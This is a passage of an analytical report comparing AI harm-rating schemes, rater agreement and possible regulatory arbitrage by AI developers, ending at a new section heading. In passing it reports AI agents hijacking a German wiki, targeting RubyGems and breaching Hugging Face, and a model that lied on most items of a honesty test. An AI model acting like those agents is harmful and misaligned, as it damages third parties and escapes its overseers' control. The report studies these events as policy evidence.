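The same case often gets very different ratings under different schemes. In this table, O marks a rating from an official body, C one from a company and R one from researchers. T means the rating follows from applying the published text. A dash means the scheme doesn't cover that kind of case, and "no" means the scheme could cover it but the case doesn't meet the definition. The chatbot case has two columns because one death and widespread distress get different ratings.

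| Scheme | Hugging Face breach | Astra's hacking ability | Missed sepsis, patient dies | Chatbot user's suicide | Distress of many chatbot users | Dutch benefits model | Copilot flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, use tier | Not high-risk (T) | – | High-risk (T) | Not high-risk (T) | Not high-risk (T) | High-risk, perhaps prohibited (T) | Not high-risk (T) |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably (T) | No (T) | Yes (T) | Yes, if the chatbot contributed (T) | Unclear (T) | Probably (T) | No (T) |
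| State frontier laws | No (O) | No (T) | – | No (T) | No (T) | – | No (T) |
| Frontier developers' policies | – | Critical (C) | – | – | – | – | – |
| FDA device class | – | – | II (T) | – | – | – | – |
| EU device class | – | – | IIb or III (T) | – | – | – | – |
| CVSS | – | – | – | – | – | – | 9.3 (C); 7.5 (O) |
| OECD definitions | Incident, perhaps serious (T) | Perhaps a serious hazard (T) | Serious incident (T) | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed (T) | Incident, perhaps serious (T) | Serious incident (T) | Perhaps a hazard (T) |
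| Harm scale, 1 to 5 | 2 or 3 (T) | – | 3 (T) | 3 (T) | 3 for several kinds of harm (R) | 4 (T) | – |

Officials and companies gave only four of these ratings: a California official's view of the breach, OpenAI's rating of Astra, and the two scores for the Copilot flaw. NIST's AI framework isn't in the table because it has no levels.

The harm scale ratings depend on rough estimates. The breach is level 3 if it cost Hugging Face more than $1 million, and level 2 if it cost less. The Dutch model reaches level 4, which starts at $100 million, because of the families' financial losses. Losses of €10,000 each for just 20,000 families would total €200 million.

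### Why the ratings differ

Astra is Critical under OpenAI's policy but isn't a serious incident under the EU AI Act, because OpenAI rated an ability and the Act's definition requires an event. Many of the dashes have a similar explanation. For example, a device class can't apply to a break-in, nor a vulnerability score to a tax office's decisions.

The schemes also cover different harms. The Dutch model reaches level 4 on the harm scale, but frontier developers' policies have no threshold for discrimination. Gomez and colleagues point out that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, over harms that are spread out or fall mostly on marginalised groups.

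Two schemes that cover the same harm may set different thresholds for it. The Hugging Face breach was probably a serious incident under EU rules, but it fell far short of California's $1 billion threshold.

The sepsis model's device classes in the US and Europe differ partly because the two systems treat likelihood differently. The FDA takes into account controls that make a death less likely, whereas under a literal reading of Europe's Rule 11, the class depends only on the worst result of a wrong decision.

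The EU AI Act gives no formula for combining likelihood and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the choice of method can change which system is rated riskier. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 5,000 units of harm, and another has a 50% chance of doing 4 units. Multiplying likelihood by harm gives 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, so the second looks riskier. A regulator who first set aside every system that could do less than 100 units of harm would look only at the first.

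Gasiola and colleagues call this second method "severity-first" and argue that the Act mostly uses it. For example, with some exceptions, the Act bans police from using real-time face recognition in public, regardless of how likely harm is in a particular case. Likelihood matters more later, when a provider argues that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list.

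Ratings also differ because only some schemes add up small harms. Distress among many chatbot users may be an incident under the OECD's definition, which includes a series of events, but California's catastrophic-risk category covers only single incidents.

Counting events separately can also make a harm look improbable, as Gasiola and colleagues explain. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming the user. Over 10 million conversations, the chance of at least one such harm is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.999999^10,000,000), and the expected number is ten. The company running the chatbot could truthfully describe the risk as tiny for one conversation or as almost certain across all 10 million. According to Sidhu and colleagues, whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many is an open problem.

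Finally, the rating can depend on who gives it. Microsoft and the NVD used the same formula for the same Copilot flaw and got 9.3 and 7.5. In much of the table, only one party gives a rating, often the company responsible. OpenAI rated Astra, and providers class their own systems under the EU AI Act.

### Which disagreements are real conflicts

One way to tell whether two ratings conflict is to ask whether one person could accept both. Someone can believe both that Astra is Critical and that it hasn't caused a serious incident, just as a loaded gun in a safe is dangerous even if it hasn't shot anyone.

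Sidhu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think several ways of sorting incidents can usefully coexist, because one may record why a failure happened and another what harm it did. But they argue that legal definitions must eventually be reconciled, because these determine what companies have to do.

The table contains a few real conflicts:

- Microsoft and the NVD can't both be right about whether the Copilot flaw let an attacker change information.
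- A sepsis model can't be in both Class IIb and Class III under the same EU rule.
- The EU and California both had to decide which events a frontier developer must report, and they drew the line in very different places.

The EU and California disagree about which failures a government needs to know about, though a company can obey both laws by reporting an event only to the EU. OpenAI's two safety documents also disagree in this way, because they set very different minimums for the worst harms.

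### The top thresholds

These are the highest thresholds for harm in four schemes. Sidhu and colleagues give the figures for the original version of New York's RAISE Act, whose definition lawmakers later replaced with California's.

| Scheme | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 in California | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| Original RAISE bill in New York | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion in damage |
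| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Harm scale, level 5 | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion or more |

In July 2025, SB 53 still set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion (California State Assembly, 2025). Lawmakers then halved the threshold for people but kept the $1 billion. They probably negotiated these figures rather than calculating them.

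From the top row to the bottom, the number of people rises 20,000-fold but the amount of money only 100-fold, so the schemes imply very different amounts of money per life. Their order also depends on the type of harm. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be "severe harm" for OpenAI but wouldn't reach the top level of the harm scale. A software failure that cost $120 billion and hurt nobody would reach that level but might fall short of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

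The thresholds don't all need to match, because they serve different purposes. But people use the word "catastrophic" for both 51 serious injuries and a million deaths, and a reader who sees only the word can't tell which it means.

Many serious events fall below all four thresholds. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

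### The harm scale and its gaps

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published the full harm scale that they used in a survey of experts. This table paraphrases four of its ten kinds of harm:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor inconvenience | None, or a contained leak of basic data |
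| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Data of more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
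| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Complete abolition of rights, or a catastrophe across continents | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

A loss of $50 billion falls between levels 4 and 5, so it has no rating. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that level 5 originally started at $10 billion. When they tested the scale, they found that some risks already cause more damage than that each year, so they raised the bottom of level 5 to $100 billion but didn't raise the top of level 4. The scale for property damage has the same gap.

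The rights column has a less obvious gap. Levels 2 and 3 both involve thousands of people, and level 4 starts at hundreds of thousands, so it isn't clear how to rate the Dutch scandal, in which 42,000 parents came forward. It is also unclear how to rate a grave violation of one person's rights.

For physical harm, the problem is the word "casualties", which often includes injured people. If an accident badly injured 500 people but killed nobody, a rater could choose level 2 because nobody died or level 4 because so many people were hurt.

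Level 4 is also wide, especially for deaths, where its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit, compared with 100 times for money. A train crash that kills 150 people and an epidemic that kills 900,000 are therefore both "severe", and the scale can't distinguish between most of the disasters that governments plan for.

The scale has changed since the survey. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates 13 kinds of harm. The three new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Months of delusion without physical injury now have a category. But the tracker still rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events.

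The tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. An older severity scale in that database also counts harm that nearly happened. If an AI system missed a case of sepsis and a nurse caught it just in time, the older scale could rate the incident "severe" because the patient nearly died. The tracker's scale would probably rate it "negligible", which includes incidents with no reported harm.

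### How far two raters agree

A scheme is much less useful if two people using it rate the same case differently. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the tracker uses language models to rate about 1,600 incidents, so its researchers wanted to know how well the models' ratings match people's. They also had to check how well people agree with each other.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two expert reviewers separately rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each of 10 incidents and chose each incident's risk level under the EU AI Act. They followed the same instructions as the models and used only the incident reports. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the Act's risk levels.

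Kappa measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into serious and not serious, and each calls half of them serious. If they were guessing, they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 80, that is 30 more than chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative number is worse than chance. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more, so a 1 against a 4 counts for much more than a 2 against a 3.

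The usual labels for 0.31 and 0.56 are "fair" and "moderate", but both scores are low for experts who read the same reports and followed the same instructions.

The score for severity may be low partly because of how kappa works. Most incidents cause only a few of the ten kinds of harm, so most ratings were probably "negligible", which makes chance agreement more common. For example, if a scale had only two levels and both raters chose "negligible" 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance. Actual agreement on 88% would give a kappa of only 0.33.

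The sample is also far too small for a precise result. Each reviewer gave only ten ratings under the EU AI Act, so changing one could move the share of exact matches by 10 percentage points and kappa by even more. The pilot shows that agreement can't be assumed, but it doesn't show that people agree more about the Act's tiers than about severity.

### How well language models did

The two reviewers discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer for each rating. The researchers then compared eight language models with those agreed answers:

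- On harm severity, several models matched or beat the human score of 0.31 with the original instructions. Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 beat it by the most.
- On the EU AI Act, four of the eight models had a negative kappa.
- The researchers then asked one model, Opus 4.6, to study the errors and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human score for severity, the Act's risk levels and the three other classifications in the pilot.

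This doesn't show that the models rate incidents as well as experts do. The human score compares two experts who worked separately, whereas the models' scores compare each model with answers the two experts had discussed and agreed on. A third expert might also have matched the agreed answers better than the first two matched each other. The researchers also tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them, so the instructions may work less well on other incidents. They plan a larger study that sets some incidents aside for testing.

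A model's answers can also change from one run to the next. Over three runs each, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, at 94% on average. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%, although it was among the best on severity.

Earlier spot checks suggested that the tracker's errors are common but usually small. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated that the tracker's severity rating may differ from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. Differences were more frequent for harms that raters have to judge qualitatively, such as rights violations, than for harms they can count.

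An error of one level can change whether a case is escalated. In the stress test by Gomez and colleagues, the chatbot and Grok cases both scored one level below the escalation threshold.

Vulnerability scores have similar problems, even though CVSS gives raters detailed definitions and a fixed formula. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated common types of flaw inconsistently. When 59 people rated the same flaws again later, 68% gave different severity ratings than before. The formula always gives the same result for the same inputs, so the differences come from the values people choose.

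### How firms class their own systems

Under the EU AI Act, the raters are often company employees with no legal training. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave an online questionnaire based on the Act to 78 employees of a large international company. They watched 11 of the employees classify real AI systems and let the other 67 work alone.

Twenty-one of the 67 employees reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether another EU product law applied and required an outside assessment. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of about 20 laws. Some employees also struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently.

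Several of the employees the researchers watched misread the list of banned practices. They considered how someone could misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong tier. Only half of the follow-up survey's respondents felt confident using the questionnaire without help.

These difficulties make inconsistent ratings likely, but Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure how often they occur. That would have required several people to classify the same system.

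appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* covers many more companies. Its researchers used a language model, followed by legal review, to class 628 German AI startups from public descriptions. They couldn't class 69 of them, often because the tier depended on details that the companies hadn't published. Of the remaining 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

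The institute concludes that the share of high-risk startups is well above the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15%. But the Commission estimated the share of AI applications that were high-risk, while the institute classed each startup by its riskiest application. The startups averaged about four applications each. If each application independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, the chance that a startup with four had at least one high-risk application would be 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. The institute's result could therefore be consistent with the Commission's estimate.

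Other studies suggest that agreement depends on how clearly the Act defines a category. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems, with kappas of 0.46 to 0.83 between pairs of raters. They agreed most on paperwork duties and least on risks specific to AI. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a language-model system correctly identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, but limited and minimal risk were hard to tell apart because the Act defines them less clearly.

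### What 272 experts expected

Rating future harm is harder than rating an incident, which raters can check against reports of what happened. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate future harm from 24 kinds of AI risk, using the harm scale. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

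The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective ones.

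With no new measures, these five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

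The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With practical measures in place, five were still above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more.

The full distributions are more informative than the ranking because the levels are ordinal, and averaging them obscures important differences. False information and dangerous capabilities have almost the same average score, 3.44 and 3.49, but false information is little more than half as likely to cause a catastrophe.

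The experts may also be too pessimistic. Many volunteered or were recruited through colleagues, and people who work on a risk may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, the estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 was only 0.01% to 0.35%, although some of those estimates used a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic harm was.

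Most importantly, Saeri and colleagues caution that different kinds of harm may not be equally bad even when they share a severity level. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths at the same level. Mylius likewise doesn't claim that the tracker's levels are equivalent across kinds of harm.

This makes the percentages hard to interpret, because experts could have had different harms in mind when they rated the same risk. Financial loss may have been the easiest to picture. The survey also covered five years of harm from a whole type of risk, while the tracker rates one incident at a time. If the experts added up losses over those five years, $20 billion a year worldwide would have been enough to reach the same "catastrophic" level as a million deaths.

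## Whether the inconsistencies produce regulatory arbitrage

When a product can get a strict rating under one rule and a mild one under another, its maker has a reason to aim for the mild one. This is regulatory arbitrage if the maker gets the product under the lighter rule without changing its risk. Critics often accuse AI companies of something like this, but many of the accusations are about something else.

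### How to recognise it

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which is high-risk under the EU AI Act. It could respond in several ways:

- It could remove the ranking and sell only a tool that schedules interviews. This is lawful narrowing, because the risk to applicants really does fall.
- It could misread the Act and put its product in the wrong tier, as some of the employees in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues did. This is an honest error.
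- It could ask lawmakers to take hiring software off the high-risk list. This is lobbying, and it changes the rule for every company.
- It could ignore its duties, which is simply breaking the law.
- It could keep the ranking, call it "preparatory sorting" in the manual and claim an exemption. This is arbitrage.

To prove arbitrage, an investigator would have to show that the company changed the product's label, design or place of launch, that its duties became lighter, and that the risk stayed the same. The last is usually the hardest to show. Timing and internal messages can help distinguish arbitrage from an honest mistake.

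A statistical test could also help detect arbitrage, but too few AI models have comparable safety scores to run it yet. If hundreds of models had such scores, and far more fell just inside a limit than just outside it, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### Five possible routes

| Route | What the company could gain | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the intended purpose | Escape from device rules or from a threshold | One disputed case, at xAI |
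| Exempt its own system | No high-risk duties under the EU AI Act | None yet, because the duties haven't started |
| Keep a model internal | Possibly no duty to report incidents in the EU | A plausible incentive only |
| Write its own threshold | Lighter safeguards, or a weaker legal commitment | Several documented disputes |
| Launch elsewhere first | A lower device class, or more time | A plausible incentive only |

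The incentive to reword a product's purpose is clearest in health, where an app that claims to manage stress avoids rules that apply to an app that claims to treat an anxiety disorder. But neither of the health cases above shows a company avoiding rules this way. OpenAI didn't drop a medical claim to keep ChatGPT outside device law, and Epic's sepsis model has escaped review because of weak enforcement, not its label.

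The closest case to regulatory arbitrage involves a rule that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set for itself. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog the Midas Project, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in a model that acts on its own.

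Stating that the model was for coding did lighten xAI's duty, but the company had in fact built it for coding. The problem is therefore more a badly drafted or badly applied threshold than a false label. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. One such score doesn't prove arbitrage, but an investigator would look for others like it in a larger sample.

Providers can't have avoided much work so far by exempting their own systems under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, because the duties for systems on the high-risk list don't apply until December 2027. After that, providers will have an obvious reason to interpret the exemption broadly.

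The EU's reporting duty may not cover a model that its developer never releases. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also points to Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts testing before a product goes on the market. A developer could therefore run its most capable model in-house, with fewer safeguards than a public model would have, and argue that it doesn't have to report incidents to the EU.

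Arnold and Llerena identify a second incentive. If a company must report only what its risk assessments contain, and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments, it can report less by assessing less. SB 53's requirement for summaries of internal risk works roughly this way.

There is no public evidence that a company has kept a model internal to avoid a report. Doing so would be expensive, since the company would give up the sales. Developers also have ordinary reasons to keep research models in-house, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a routine test.

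The maker of a sepsis tool might benefit from launching in the US before Europe, because the tool could be in the middle device class in the US and the top one in Europe. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold some AI features back from the EU, but it blamed the EU's competition rules, not a risk rating. Delaying launch in one region helps a frontier developer less, because a model can do harm before it launches anywhere.

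### Writing one's own threshold

Most of the documented disputes concern thresholds that companies set for themselves. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and others, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. Each company therefore decides much of what the law requires of it.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic openly took advantage of this. Just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

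This nearly meets the definition of arbitrage, because the models and their risks were the same under either document and Anthropic chose the one that bound it less. But SB 53 did not require the company to file its most ambitious policy. If every voluntary promise became enforceable, companies would probably promise less, which is a respectable reason to keep the two separate. The public still loses something, because an auditor who checks Anthropic against the less demanding document will learn little about whether it kept its promises in the other.

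Google's case is about what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

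If Google presented a new model as an old one, doing so delayed the published evaluation by seven days. The changed label would then have lightened Google's duty, but Gallagher infers this from the dates and scores, and Google may well have done the testing its framework required.

The best evidence of the incentive comes from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original policy, wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. He is hardly neutral, but he was also admitting to pressure that a company had little reason to disclose.

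### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in hacking under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests. In one of them, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

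A High rating calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour inside the company. OpenAI monitored its in-house use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

OpenAI added a note explaining why it had gone ahead. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant to apply only when a model was both High in hacking and capable of long-range autonomy (working independently for long periods). OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this second capability, and it promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

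The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said its tests and the judgement of its internal experts had shown no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

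The framework's wording allows either reading, but OpenAI's claim about autonomy is weaker. The system card admits that the company had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. It also contains evidence on both sides:

- OpenAI's own analysis of the simulated attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's AI testing centre saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours.
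- The security company Irregular gave it a set of long, multi-stage attacks, and it completed none of them.

OpenAI was also cautious about only one of two uncertainties. It couldn't rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It had no good test for long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked it, and only this second assumption removed a duty.

This still isn't clearly arbitrage. OpenAI gave the model the stricter label and then read the attached duty narrowly. It didn't lower the model's rating, move the launch or change the design. If anyone at OpenAI had written down the narrow reading before the model existed, the note was a late correction of a drafting mistake. If not, OpenAI probably interpreted the rule to suit the product.

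No authority has publicly decided the question. In February, the California attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny whether it was investigating. The Midas Project raised the issue of the missing safeguards again after the Hugging Face breach, and Nolan reports no specific answer from OpenAI.

In September, the Midas Project made a broader accusation, that OpenAI had breached SB 53 at least three times this year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

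OpenAI had rated those models under its Preparedness Framework, the older of its two documents with different definitions of catastrophe. Astra was rated Critical for hacking under that framework, so using it didn't hide a bad hacking rating. But the watchdog points out that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the July breach had just illustrated. If OpenAI was required to publish a tier for loss of control, omitting it was a breach of the law rather than arbitrage, which involves finding a lighter rule and complying with it.

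The law firm O'Melveny gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's yearly revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026, and at that rate $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. A company facing fines that small relative to its revenue has little financial need to arrange its business to avoid the rule.

Companies can face greater liability under other laws than under SB 53. The California attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November over the Hugging Face breach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws on its first page and calls the attack "entirely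 foreseeable". The breach led to this lawsuit even though a state official placed it below SB 53's reporting threshold.

### Companies that accept more duties than they must

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, although Constantin reports that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. A company seeking arbitrage would have used that doubt to avoid reporting. But the disclosure counts against the arbitrage theory only to the extent that the duty to report was in doubt. Herbosch argues that the breach was reportable, in which case OpenAI was only doing what the law required.

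OpenAI's record on two other incidents is mixed. It filed a report about the German website that its agents took over. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the filing on September 7. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers had discovered the takeover. Euractiv reports that the Commission had received no formal report about the agents that targeted RubyGems.

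On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. These changes would narrow the regulatory gap that gives developers a reason to keep a model internal.

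OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of an incident, covering conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face breach well, but it might exclude agents that take over a public website without reading confidential information. OpenAI also made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

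OpenAI's request for more regulation may be self-interested. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that costly rules could give established companies a "moat" against newer ones. OpenAI made a similar argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

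Large developers would gain little competitive advantage at first, because SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Kimura's argument is stronger for mid-sized competitors, and would be stronger for smaller ones if lawmakers later extended the rules to them. He also thinks the protections may be needed, which they could be even if they favor large developers.

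Lobbying for a heavier rule to raise a rival's costs isn't arbitrage. It suggests that a large company may gain more from strict duties that everyone shares than from a loophole. OpenAI also wants states to adopt compatible laws that could grow into a national standard. Inconsistent rules seem to hurt a company that operates everywhere more than they help it.

### What banking shows

Nobody has yet measured regulatory arbitrage in AI, but economists have measured it in banking. US supervisors give each bank a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating brings closer supervision and can limit what the bank may do.

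Many banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation as a natural experiment. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank can't choose a lenient examiner for a bad year. If ratings across many banks rise and fall with the examiner, the examiner is causing the change rather than the banks.

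Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits under federal examiners, and they held more capital relative to their assets.

The leniency appears to have done harm, since more banks failed and fewer repaid their government rescue money where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency to the greater weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

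This is strong evidence of inconsistency but not of arbitrage, because the banks couldn't choose their examiners. Better evidence of arbitrage comes from banks that change supervisor by changing their charter. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that supervisors rated incoming banks more favourably than similar banks they already oversaw. The incoming banks also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, so the better ratings didn't reflect lower risk.

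Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, drew a more favorable conclusion from earlier switches. Banks generally earned higher returns after switching without a matching rise in risk, which suggests that many wanted a supervisor better suited to their business. Congress evidently worried about banks that switch to avoid strict supervision, and since 2010 federal law has generally stopped a bank under a serious enforcement order from escaping it by changing its charter.

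The first lesson for AI is that trained people applying the same scale to the same institution can differ in a consistent direction, and that this difference can matter. The pilot study of the MIT tracker found low agreement between two experts, but its 10 incidents were too few to show whether one kind of rater is reliably more lenient. A rotation of raters like the one in banking could test for such a difference.

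The comparison fails because examiners rate banks, whereas AI companies mostly rate their own models. AI developers have less choice of regulator than banks, which can choose between supervisors, because selling in the EU brings a developer under EU law wherever it is based. But developers have far more control over the standard, since banks can't write the CAMELS scale. Researchers can also count bank failures and look up the date of every switch between supervisors. AI has had no comparable run of failures, and a company can reinterpret a threshold without anyone outside knowing.

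### Ratings or duties

The evidence that inconsistent ratings have led to widespread regulatory arbitrage in AI is weak. Stronger evidence suggests that companies use their control over their own thresholds to reduce their obligations, but it comes largely from one watchdog, and the companies dispute several of its accounts.

Any gain for companies comes from differences in what they are required to do. Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw a higher score (9.3) than the NVD did (7.5), but neither score put a heavier legal duty on the company. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, both sides accepted the High rating and disagreed only about what it required. The difference between Anthropic's two documents likewise matters because only one is legally enforceable.

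Giving every scheme the same severity levels would do little to reduce the incentive for regulatory arbitrage if the schemes still imposed unequal duties. Closing specific gaps would do more. For example, the EU could apply its reporting duty to internal models, or a company could be required to publish how it interprets a threshold before it tests the model.

The EU AI Act will provide a better test once its high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Providers that exempt their own systems will have to register them, so regulators can count the exemptions and check a random sample to see whether the risk is as low as the provider judged.

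## What could justify ranking one harm above another

Equal duties would remove most of the incentive for regulatory arbitrage, but lawmakers would still have to decide which harms deserve heavier duties. Most of the schemes rank harms without explaining why one is worse than another.

Suppose one AI system causes one death, and another leaves 100,000 people mildly anxious for a year. Health economists, human-rights bodies and philosophers have all developed ways to compare harms like these, and they don't all agree on which is worse.

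### Counting lost years of healthy life

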